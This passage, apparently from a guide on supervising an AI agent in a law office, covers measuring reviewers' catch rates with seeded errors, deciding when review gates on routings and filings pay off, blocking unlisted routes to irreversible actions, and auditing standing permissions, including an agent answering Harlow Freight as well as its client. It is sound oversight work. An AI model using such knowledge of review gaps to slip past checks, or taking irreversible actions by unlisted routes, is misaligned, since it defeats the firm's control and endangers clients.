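Twenty seeded errors are enough for a rough decision. If reviewers catch ten, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 30% to 70%. In the hypothetical day, the whole interval is above the 25% catch rate that a gate on routings needs, before counting wrongful stops. Each reviewer will usually have too few results for the office to compare reviewers. If everyone misses the same error, the office should suspect the screen or the length of the queue before blaming a reviewer.

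The right response to a low catch rate depends on the size of the loss. If reviewers catch fewer than 25% of routing errors even after the office has improved the screen, the office should drop that review and rely on the receiving lawyer. For filings, a 20-minute review that catches fewer than 18% of errors also costs more than it saves, but removing it would leave an expected loss of $600 per filing. The office should instead add a check that does not depend on the same reader, such as software that counts the days from a confirmed date, or stop the agent from filing at all. A second reader may help less than the partners expect. Chen and Howe cite evidence that two people searching the same images tend to miss the same targets.

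A gate can also become unnecessary because the agent improves. If reviewers catch half of the wrong routings, a $3 review pays for itself only while more than 1% of routings are wrong. The office could consider removing the gate after about 300 consecutive correct routings, which takes 12 working days at 25 a day. Someone other than the usual reviewer has to check those 300. After removing the gate, the office should keep sampling routings and restore the gate if errors return or a supplier changes the model.

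The office should act on some findings without waiting for a statistic. If anyone discovers an unlisted route to an irreversible action, the office should block that route the same day. If a wrong deadline reaches a client, the office should suspend the agent's letters about deadlines until it knows which checkpoint failed and has checked other recent letters for the same error.

Standing permissions need their own review, perhaps once a month. The office manager lists each one with its owner, exact limits and last use, then reads a sample of the actions that ran under it. AWS suggests asking for fresh confirmation at set intervals for any higher-risk action allowed to run this way. The office could let every permission expire after 90 days unless its owner renews it, and cancel any that nobody has used. For appointment confirmations, the sample should include requests from people other than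 the client, because a sample of Ms Reyes's own messages would not show that the agent also answers Harlow Freight.
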